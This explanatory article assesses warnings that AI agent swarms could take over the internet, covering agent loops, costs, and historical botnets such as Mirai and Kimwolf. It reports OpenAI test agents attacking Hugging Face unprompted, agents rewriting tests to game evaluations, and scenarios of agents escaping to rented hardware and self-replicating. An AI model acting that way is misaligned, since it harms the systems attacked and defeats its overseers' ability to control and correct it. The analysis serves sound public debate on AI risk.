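# Warnings that swarms of AI agents could overrun the internet, and the evidence for them

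## What agents, swarms, worms and botnets are

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Businesses already use agents to write software and do office work. A swarm is a large number of agents that share information or divide work towards a common goal, whether or not anyone intended them to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Many security experts called this far-fetched. Assessing the warning requires knowing how agents run, what they cost, and how they differ from the worms and botnets that have caused harm on the internet for decades.

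### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or load a web page. A second, far smaller program does those things, and the two together make an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The smaller program combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. In a step called inference, the model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

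Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a faulty program. The agent lists the files in one round, opens the one most likely to contain the fault in the next, then changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and changes another line. A single request can lead to hundreds of rounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among the things an agent can do with little or no human oversight.

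Every round requires another inference, and the prompt keeps growing. If each round adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the hundredth prompt is 100,000 tokens long, and the hundred prompts together come to 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. The provider can store its computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin explains that the model's work then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to the square of its length. Even so, the model's computation usually costs much more than the network traffic. A model can also handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

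An agent's work is usually split between two places. The Codex loop, for example, runs on the user's own computer and calls a model over the internet. The address it calls is a setting, so the loop is not tied to one model, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out.

The loop is easy to move around, but the model can run only on a machine with enough memory to hold its weights and enough processing power to use them. A trained model consists of these weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model on such a machine. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, while a home router often has less than one gigabyte of memory. Ordinary malware commonly takes up between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes, so it can run on the router, a cheap camera or almost anything else with a processor.

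So an attacker who wants an agent on a hijacked device has to install a large model on a machine that can run it, or install only the small loop and have it call a model elsewhere. That connection is a weak point because it needs an account or a server, somebody has to pay for the inference, and whoever runs the model can refuse the calls. Smaller models are somewhat easier to install. One with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes about 4 gigabytes and runs on a decent laptop, but it is much less capable than the best models.

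### Worms, botnets and floods of traffic

A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without a person's help. For example, a worm might infect an office computer through a known flaw in its file-sharing software, try the other addresses on the network, and copy itself onto eleven machines with the same flaw. Each copy then starts trying other addresses.

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that someone controls remotely. An attacker could build one by logging in to 50,000 home security cameras whose owners never changed the factory password, and installing a small program that checks for commands. The cameras would keep filming, so their owners would not notice. The standard example is Mirai, a botnet built largely from cameras and routers.

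The operator often orders a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic that makes a site or service unreachable. If each of the 50,000 cameras sends one megabit per second to the same online shop, the shop receives 50 gigabits per second, and real customers cannot get through.

One attack can involve all of these, since a worm can assemble the botnet that sends the flood. None of this requires AI, but a simple worm cannot get past an obstacle its programmer did not foresee. If the office machines have the latest security update, the worm will fail on all of them until a person writes a new version.

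Agents in a swarm, by contrast, can change what they do in response to what the others find. If twenty agents were asked to find out why a company's website is slow, one might look at the database, find a query that takes nine seconds and record it in a shared file. The others would read the note, drop what they were doing and try out repairs to the query. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gives much the same description in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, saying that agents divide the work, leave notes for one another and change approach when something blocks them. This flexibility requires running a model at every step, so each extra agent adds to somebody's computing bill. An extra camera in a botnet costs the operator almost nothing, because the camera's owner pays for the electricity.

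Computer scientists used the word "swarm" long before language models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 book, covers the older sense, in which many simple agents, like birds in a flock, produce joint behaviour that appears only at a scale beyond the reasoning of any one of them. An AI swarm also has many agents, but they are not simple. Each has its own prompt and receives information from the others only through what enters that prompt. This makes the swarm less unified than David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, suggested when he told CBS News that a swarm resembles a colony of bees and that one might even think of the colony as a single mind. However, work by Hayler and colleagues, cited in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, a 2026 paper on agents that share a memory, found that leading agents coordinated well with copies of their own model and poorly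 with other models in very simple games.

To spread as a worm does, an AI model would have to self-replicate, which means placing a working copy of itself, or of another model, on a new machine. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, 200 gigabytes of model weights take about four and a half hours to transfer, while a 200-kilobyte worm takes less than a fiftieth of a second. The new machine must also be able to run the model.

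### Where swarms come from

Most swarms exist because a developer built them, and their work can be routine. CBS News gives the example of hospital agents that retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) gives the examples of software maintenance, laboratory research, online retail and running a delivery company.

Designers often decide which agent does what, but they don't have to. *s³* (2026) trained teams of identical copies of one model, with no leader, roles or order of turns, and rewarded them for cooperating. On two tasks, these teams did better than the best attempt from the same number of agents working alone. Both groups had the same training budget and the same output budget per agent, so the gain did not simply come from more computing. However, the tasks tested how well agents share and use information,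 where one would expect a team to do well.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much bigger swarm, which OpenAI set to work in September 2026 on the open Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI divided the agents into groups. Agents could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI gave some groups versions of the Navier–Stokes question that called for a proof and gave others versions that called for a disproof.

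Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them this result, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that produced the Navier–Stokes solution ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. People steered this swarm between stages but did not approve its individual steps. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted just after the announcement that no one had independently verified the proof, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as resolved.

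OpenAI counted about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a blog note, the programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, or very roughly $650 for each of 10,000 agents. This is only a guide, because OpenAI used an unreleased model whose running costs are unknown and the calculation excludes the text that the agents read. It is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives cited to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Metz's New York Times report, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, attributes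 the expense to the electricity that the specialised chips need and quotes an OpenAI researcher who says such costs tend to fall.

The same agents sent 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes. A person reading one every ten seconds, without sleep, would need about 312 days to read them all. OpenAI reports that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, but at this volume software must have done most of the monitoring. Davenport (2026) concludes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most and that governments should outlaw large swarms. He bases the figure of ten on his own judgement rather than an experiment, but the message count makes it hard to argue that anyone could follow thousands of agents.

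An attacker can direct a swarm just as a developer can, and Davenport cites an Anthropic report of hackers who do so. The attacker may use the same loop and tools, but has to get around the model's protections or find a model without any.

Finally, agents can form a swarm even when their developer meant each of them to work alone. They only need a place where one agent can write and another can read, such as a shared folder or a temporary file store. Researchers had shown many times that agents coordinate when someone sets them up to do it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* examines whether they also do so unprompted, through a channel that nobody presented as one, which earlier work had not measured. The paper cites the attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as a large-scale example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent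 Systems* (2026) describes behaviour that arises between agents and that no agent shows alone. Developers who test one agent at a time will not find such behaviour, so they can easily miss the possibility that a swarm will form.

### Limits on agents, and tests of them

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The stored copy of the internet in OpenAI's mathematics run served a similar purpose, because agents could read it without contacting live sites. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex applies to the built-in tool for running commands, while tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

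Safeguards are the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block harmful requests. Testers often switch them off to find out what the model can do at its worst, so the results do not carry over directly to the product that customers get. This difference matters less for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that users can remove these models' safeguards fairly easily and that nobody can reverse the release. They put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks. If that gap holds, an ability that a closed model shows today with its safeguards off could be available to anyone within about a year.

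Tests are vulnerable to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, an agent asked to make a faulty program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish a test from real use.

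The second habit makes it harder to measure propensity, which is what a system tends to do without being told, as opposed to capability, which is what it can do when told. An agent that breaks into a practice server on instruction has shown capability. If it was told to tidy a spreadsheet and broke into a server along the way, that is evidence of propensity. It is also an uninstructed attack, meaning an attack by an agent on a system that no person told it to attack. Such an attack requires no hostile aim, since an agent that breaks into the computer holding its exam answers may be trying only to raise its score.

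## The warning that a swarm could take over the internet, and the first objections

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. Dario Amodei has warned about what a more capable swarm might do.

### What Amodei wrote

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the July attack did little economic damage. But he thought a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with ...". He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the figure to rise if AI grew more powerful without guardrails.

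Amodei posted the essay on his own website on 12 September 2026, so the 6 to 12 months run from mid-March to mid-September 2027. He feared that a swarm might become able to do this in that period, but he did not predict that one would, and he gave no probability. Some coverage was less careful. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* put the takeover itself 6 to 12 months away. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* cut the words about greater capabilities from the quotation, which made it seem that the July swarm's misalignment would have been enough.

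The warning combines several claims, and Amodei gave much more support for some than for others. He expected agents to become more capable because he thought AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors. He assumed that misalignment would stay about the same, which is reasonable in a warning about what happens if nobody acts. He offered very little support for the claim that the swarm could spread to devices all over the internet and stay on them while their owners tried to remove it. The damage figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is also oddly low for the loss of the entire internet. The world economy produces very roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so the figure fits a severe but limited disruption better than a lasting takeover.

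Amodei used the warning to argue for slowing down AI development, though the speed-up in progress was his other main reason, so the case for a slowdown does not depend on the botnet alone. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments.
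3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that this did not require the company to slow its own training runs.

Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. But by his own timeline, there is little time to arrange such a delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him conceding that laws can take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, and he thought a global pause unlikely.

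### Many networks, but a few big suppliers

Several experts objected that the internet has no central point an attacker could seize. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described it as a network of networks, connected by millions of routers that come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the phone-security company iVerify, similarly told Axios that a complete takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). She also asked what "take over" would mean, which Amodei had not explained.

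If taking over the internet means controlling every network, her objection and Misra's are very strong. A flaw in one company's routers usually gives an attacker no way into another company's. A swarm could look for new flaws as it spread, which a simple worm cannot do, so the variety of equipment would slow it down without necessarily stopping it. But it would have to break into almost every network, and keep control of them, before anyone could fairly say that it had taken over the entire internet.

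Misra added that the internet's designers built it to survive the loss of any part. That is more reassuring about an attacker who wants to break the network than about a botnet operator, who needs the network working in order to send commands.

Variety is also a much weaker defence when many organisations depend on the same software. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of Doppel, which sells protection against online impersonation, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage. They would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Sabin mentions researchers at the company Calif who used AI models to help build a worm for WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The worm could hijack an account and spread to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking a link or file. People directed that work, but it illustrates how widely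 an attack can spread through a single flaw in one popular product.

Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* cites a bigger example from 2024, when a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world. This supports Madduluri's point about how widely damage can spread from one supplier. However, the firm itself sent out the fault by accident, through a channel its customers trusted. An attacker would first have to get into the supplier and past its checks. The outage is also a poor guide to how long a swarm could keep control, because the update disabled machines and a botnet needs its machines to keep running.

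Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. This is plausible, especially where defenders are slow. Schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software and build defences, according to Gulf News. But Nelson's claim is far smaller than Amodei's, and Misra could accept it without changing his mind about the internet as a whole.

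Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack like the one in July could happen on a bigger scale, and that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". He worries most about an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI, which would not need to plan any harm. An agent told to collect data, for instance, might break into websites to get data it could not obtain otherwise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that agents could paralyse the internet but thinks they might cut off a region by hacking a power station, or by stealing an authorised user's credentials and ordering the station to shut down. The variety of the world's routers would not protect against either method.

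### Whether anyone could cut off the computing

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected that a swarm could not get enough computing power. Advanced chips are scarce, and governments restrict their export. Thickstun told CBS News that agents would need human help to obtain many more. He also said in Gulf News that the current smart models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them.

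That probably overstates what one copy needs. A 200-gigabyte model fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, though the best models may need several servers. Thickstun's argument is more convincing for a large swarm, because thousands of agents working at once need far more processing power than one.

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute made the same objection in terms of cost and control. He told Sabin that the provider of a commercial model can cut a swarm off, and that attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing themselves. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee said. At the public price that Simon Willison used to estimate the cost of OpenAI's mathematics run, 10,000 agents would cost on the order of $50 million a month. A criminal group might be able to pay that rate for a few days, but it would have to keep paying to maintain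 a persistent botnet.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on risks from technology, told Gulf News how AI agents might escape. A system that bends the rules could contact a cloud provider and arrange to run on hardware outside its developer's control. It might pay for the service itself, or the people paying might not know it was there. Either way, its developer could no longer turn it off. It could then hack more hardware or find money, for example in Bitcoin.

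An agent would find it hard to leave its developer. It would need a copy of its own weights, which companies guard, or would have to continue as a weaker open-weight model. Even then, the cloud provider could close the account. Aguirre is more convincing on the possibility that nobody notices, since a provider can't cut off a swarm it doesn't know about. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), OpenAI detected unusual activity from its own agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

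Thickstun said the fears would seem more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems. Some evidence now exists. The newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a prototype virus, built by university and industry researchers, that runs AI models on the processors of the computers it infects. This weakens the claim that a swarm must pay for its computing, though a laboratory prototype is far from a global swarm.

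A swarm would not need a model on every device. Agents on a few servers could write ordinary malware and install it on millions of cameras and routers. The computing power needed would then depend mostly on the number of agents and hardly at all on the number of devices. This seems to be the most natural reading of Amodei's phrase "persistent botnet", and the shortage of chips is a much weaker objection to it. Lee's point still partly holds, because cutting off the servers would leave the malware in place but with no agents to adapt it when defenders responded.

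### Safeguards that were off, and steps that were missing

Sabin also objected that Amodei appeared to extrapolate from what METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were in a pre-release hacking test, and OpenAI had turned off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. So the attack is weak evidence about what a released product would do for an ordinary customer.

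This swarm formed inside an AI company, so it is better evidence about what can happen there. AI companies are likely to test their most capable models with the safeguards off before anyone else can use them, and Amodei's scenario does not require a customer. The objection is also little reassurance about criminals, who can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

Some experts doubted that the agents had gone rogue. Misra told Gulf News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, that they communicated because training had rewarded it, and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence. If they are right, better sandboxes might prevent a repeat without a slowdown in AI progress.

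Amodei had anticipated part of this, writing that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Negligence and misalignment can both contribute to an attack, because a weak sandbox lets agents out and their training affects what they do next. Misra's own explanation, that training rewarded the agents for communicating, is a reason to examine the training as well as the sandbox.

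Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, was the bluntest of Sabin's critics. He called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots without showing how they could become reality. That is a fair complaint about a warning that includes dates and a dollar figure, though it does not prove Amodei wrong. To justify those figures, Amodei would have needed to explain how the agents would get enough computing power, how they would break into so many kinds of device, and why nobody would manage to remove them.

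He would also have needed to address the defenders, who have AI too. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company had defended itself with AI. According to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, the company used a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A swarm that improves for another 6 to 12 months will face defenders who have had the same time to improve, although small organisations may not keep up.

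Notch's complaint also applies to some of Amodei's supporters. Madduluri did not show how agents would break into the big software providers, and Aguirre's account of escape to rented hardware is a list of things that could happen. Their claims are smaller or more specific, and so easier to believe, but they still need evidence.

### Who stands to gain

Amodei runs Anthropic, which would benefit if people believed its technology was extraordinarily powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Limits on the pace of progress could also help whichever company is ahead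 when they take effect.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that reactions to the essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the share sale to calling its proposal far too weak. He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. These suspicions are a good reason not to give the forecast extra weight because a chief executive made it, but they don't show that it is false. A chief executive who says that his industry's products might wreck the internet also risks frightening off customers and investors.

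Security companies have interests too, since fear of attacks helps sell protection, but their employees were on both sides of the argument. Madduluri and Nelson work for companies that sell security products, and so do Dhamani and Notch, who played the threat down. A company that already sells defences against familiar attacks may also prefer to hear that AI has changed little. Misra and Thickstun, who work at universities and have less obvious commercial stakes, both thought a takeover of the internet unlikely.

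### Replies from other AI leaders, and what Amodei said next

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied within hours. He agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Das (2026) reports in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

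These replies were about the slowdown, and none of the three men endorsed the botnet forecast or its dates in them, so their support does not independently confirm the forecast. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* did not count Altman's or Musk's reply as a full endorsement even of the three-step plan. There was also precedent for doubting that a slowdown would happen. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* recalls that Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI training, and the pause never came. Pankit Desai, who heads the security company Sequretek, told Das that competition would keep the companies from slowing down this time too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

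Amodei spoke in broader terms at the same Security Council meeting as Delangue. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks and said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. The agency's account does not mention a botnet. Delangue told the council that the July attack had taught his company how "sci-fi imagery" can stoke public fear, and he argued against making decisions based on fear. He also has a commercial interest, since Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing models openly.

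Anthropic came closest to restating the warning in a company post on 12 October. According to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026), the post affirmed Amodei's view and tried to explain how such a botnet might work. It said that AI models could become able to replicate themselves across the internet by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. That is earlier than Amodei's window, but the claim is smaller because it concerns the ability to spread, not a complete takeover. Anthropic's experiments used small and medium-sized models, which struggled to complete the whole process reliably. The company also expected agents to run on all types of hardware, with some agents outside human control, but said this prediction went beyond those experiments.

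The post began to supply the steps that Notch had found missing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considered it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He said that there might be no single place to shut down an AI worm that ran on many devices without a central service. In that case, the constraint that Lee had described would no longer apply.

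In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarised the three steps of his September essay but left the botnet out of that summary. He still wanted to slow AI development, but called halting it infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. By then the agreement among AI leaders had weakened. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports that on 25 November, a week after Anthropic's record stock-market debut, Amodei had to deny that he wanted humanity to surrender its free will to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had both criticised the idea of handing society over to machines.

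The September warning was still affecting how people interpreted the news in November, when outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reports that Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, passed on an unnamed contact's belief that a superintelligence might be responsible, although he himself was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. The aviation agency's outage turned out to involve a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity.

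## What botnets without AI have done to the internet

Ordinary botnets have knocked famous websites offline for hours, and police and companies have broken up many of them. An AI botnet would have to go beyond that record to count as something new. The best-documented ordinary botnet is Mirai, which appeared in August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity.

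### How Mirai found its devices

Each infected device sent probes to random internet addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely. When a device responded, Mirai tried ten random username and password pairs from a list of 62. Many were factory settings, and the passwords included "123456", "admin" and "password". If a pair worked, Mirai reported it to a server the attacker controlled. A separate program then logged in, checked what kind of processor the device had and installed a matching version of the malware. The newly infected device shut down rival malware and waited for commands while it probed for more victims.

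Vishal Misra's argument that the variety of equipment protects the internet looks weaker after Mirai. The malware infected cameras, video recorders, routers and printers from many manufacturers because it exploited easily guessed passwords rather than a particular piece of software. But Mirai could infect only devices with that weakness, and these were very unevenly spread, with ten network operators having 44 per cent of the infections.

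Antonakakis and colleagues measured the Mirai botnet by monitoring traffic to 4.7 million internet addresses and picking out Mirai's probes, which were easy to recognise because of a quirk in its code. They counted the devices probing at the start of each hour. Counting every address that sent a probe would have greatly overstated the botnet's size, because home devices often change address. Probes came from 55.4 million addresses over the seven months, but the botnet had only about 600,000 devices at its peak.

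### How fast a botnet grows, and when it dies

On 1 August 2016, one server scanned the internet for about two hours. The Mirai botnet appeared about 40 minutes later, and 834 devices began probing the internet in the first minute. The botnet had 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours.

A simple formula describes this kind of growth:

N(t) = N0 × e^((b − r)t)

Here N0 is the number of infected devices at the start, N(t) is the number after t hours, and e is about 2.718. The rate b is the number of new infections each infected device causes per hour, and r is the fraction of infected devices the botnet loses per hour, for example because their owners restart them. If b is greater than r, the botnet doubles every ln 2 / (b − r) hours, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

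Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes, so b − r was 0.693 / 1.25 hours, or about 0.55 per hour. If hardly anyone was removing Mirai then, each infected device added another roughly every 1.8 hours. Earlier worms had spread faster, with Code Red doubling every 37 minutes and Blaster every 9 minutes. The researchers suggest that Mirai may have been slower because its devices had limited resources, because it had to guess passwords, or because the server that installed the malware could not keep up.

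At a steady 75 minutes per doubling, 834 devices would double 16 times in 20 hours and reach about 55 million. The actual total was more than 800 times smaller, which means the average doubling time was about 3.2 hours. The formula assumes that b and r stay constant, but b falls as victims run out. Once Mirai has infected half of the vulnerable devices, half of the probes that would earlier have found a victim reach a device that is already infected. So a forecast based on a botnet's first few hours can be far too high.

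The formula also shows why a botnet dies out when r is greater than b. An infected device stays in the botnet for 1/r hours on average and infects b/r others in that time. If b is 0.1 per hour and r is 0.2, then 1,000 devices infect 500 more, those infect 250, and so on. The botnet halves about every seven hours.

Mirai grew, levelled off and shrank within seven months. In September 2016 it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, so new infections and removals were about equal. In late November some operators began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers. This raised the rate of new infections, and the total briefly reached 600,000. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. Over those roughly 90 days, removals exceeded new infections by an average of about 2 per cent of the botnet per day, enough to halve it every five weeks.

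The November surge is the part of this history most relevant to AI. Mirai's operators had to find or copy a new method of attack themselves, and the surge faded soon after Deutsche Telekom, the German provider, repaired its routers. AI agents could keep b high for much longer if they found a new flaw whenever defenders fixed the last one. However, a botnet that carried its own AI model would also need machines able to run it.

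### The attack on Dyn

Before a browser can load a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address through the domain name system, or DNS. An American company called Dyn answered these lookups for many large sites. On 21 October 2016, Mirai devices flooded Dyn with traffic. Many people could not reach Twitter, Spotify, GitHub, CNN or the PlayStation Network, although the flood was not aimed at most of those sites' own servers.

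Accounts differ on how long the attack on Dyn lasted. Dyn's statement, reprinted in Channel Futures' *Dyn*, describes a first wave of about two hours that mainly affected users on the US East Coast, a second, more global wave of just over an hour, and a third that had no effect on customers. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks from points around the world, measured nearly two and a half hours for the first phase and four and three-quarter hours for the second. During the second phase, between 25 and 75 per cent of lookups sent to Dyn went unanswered. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded a command for a five-hour flood, which fits the longer timeline better.

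ThousandEyes found more than 1,200 affected domains among those its customers monitored, and the true number was certainly higher. But Dyn did not fail completely. Amazon, which also used a second DNS provider, slowed down but avoided the outages that hit many of Dyn's other customers.

Dyn at first said the attack had involved tens of millions of internet addresses. Within a week it cut its estimate to at most 100,000 devices, according to The Register's *How many Internet of S**t devices knocked out Dyn?* (2016). In its second statement, quoted by Tripwire, Dyn partly attributed the higher figure to a "retry storm" caused by the outage. When lookups failed, ordinary servers kept repeating their requests, which looked like part of the attack.

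The botnet that attacked Dyn was also attacking PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services that day, so Antonakakis and colleagues think gaming was probably the target and Dyn's other customers suffered by accident. The attack is a strong example of Rahul Madduluri's point that an attacker can do widespread damage through one supplier, since the botnet was mostly primitive and had no more devices than a mid-sized town has people.

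Attempts to attack everything at once have achieved much less. One Mirai command targeted every address in IPv4, the internet's main addressing system. It probably had little effect because the traffic was spread across about four billion addresses. Mirai operators also attacked Lonestar Cell, a telecoms company in Liberia, 616 times. Some reports said these attacks badly damaged the whole country's internet connection, but others disputed this, and the study could not determine which were right.

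### Kimwolf and the takedown of March 2026

Mirai's source code appeared on a hackers' forum on 30 September 2016, and other people soon built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure. Some of the botnets attacked each other. Almost ten years later, criminals were still using descendants of the code.

One of these, Kimwolf, took over Android television boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, an analysis by researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, estimates that it infected more than 1.8 million devices. XLab had gained control of one of the domain names that infected devices contacted for instructions, and on 4 December 2025 it saw connections from 1.83 million IP addresses. XLab calls its estimate conservative because some devices were switched off and others used control servers it could not observe. But a device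 that changes address during the day can be counted twice. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than one million. Kimwolf was clearly bigger than Mirai, though its exact size is uncertain.

Kimwolf also reached devices that home routers normally shield from outside contact. Random probing of the kind Mirai used would have missed many television boxes behind those routers, but Kimwolf got in through residential proxy networks, which pass customers' internet traffic through devices in other people's homes. Tom Scholl, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) that this gave the botnet access to the home networks. The security company Synthient disclosed the flaw on 2 January 2026. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, according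 to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), but several other botnets copied the method.

The Hacker News reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic, blamed Kimwolf and its older relative Aisuru for an attack that reached 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025. The attack lasted 35 seconds, and its rate was about 50 times that of Mirai's record attack on the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. Cloudflare's figures in Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) show that most attacks in 2025 ended within ten minutes, which is too short to cause a long outage but leaves people little time to respond.

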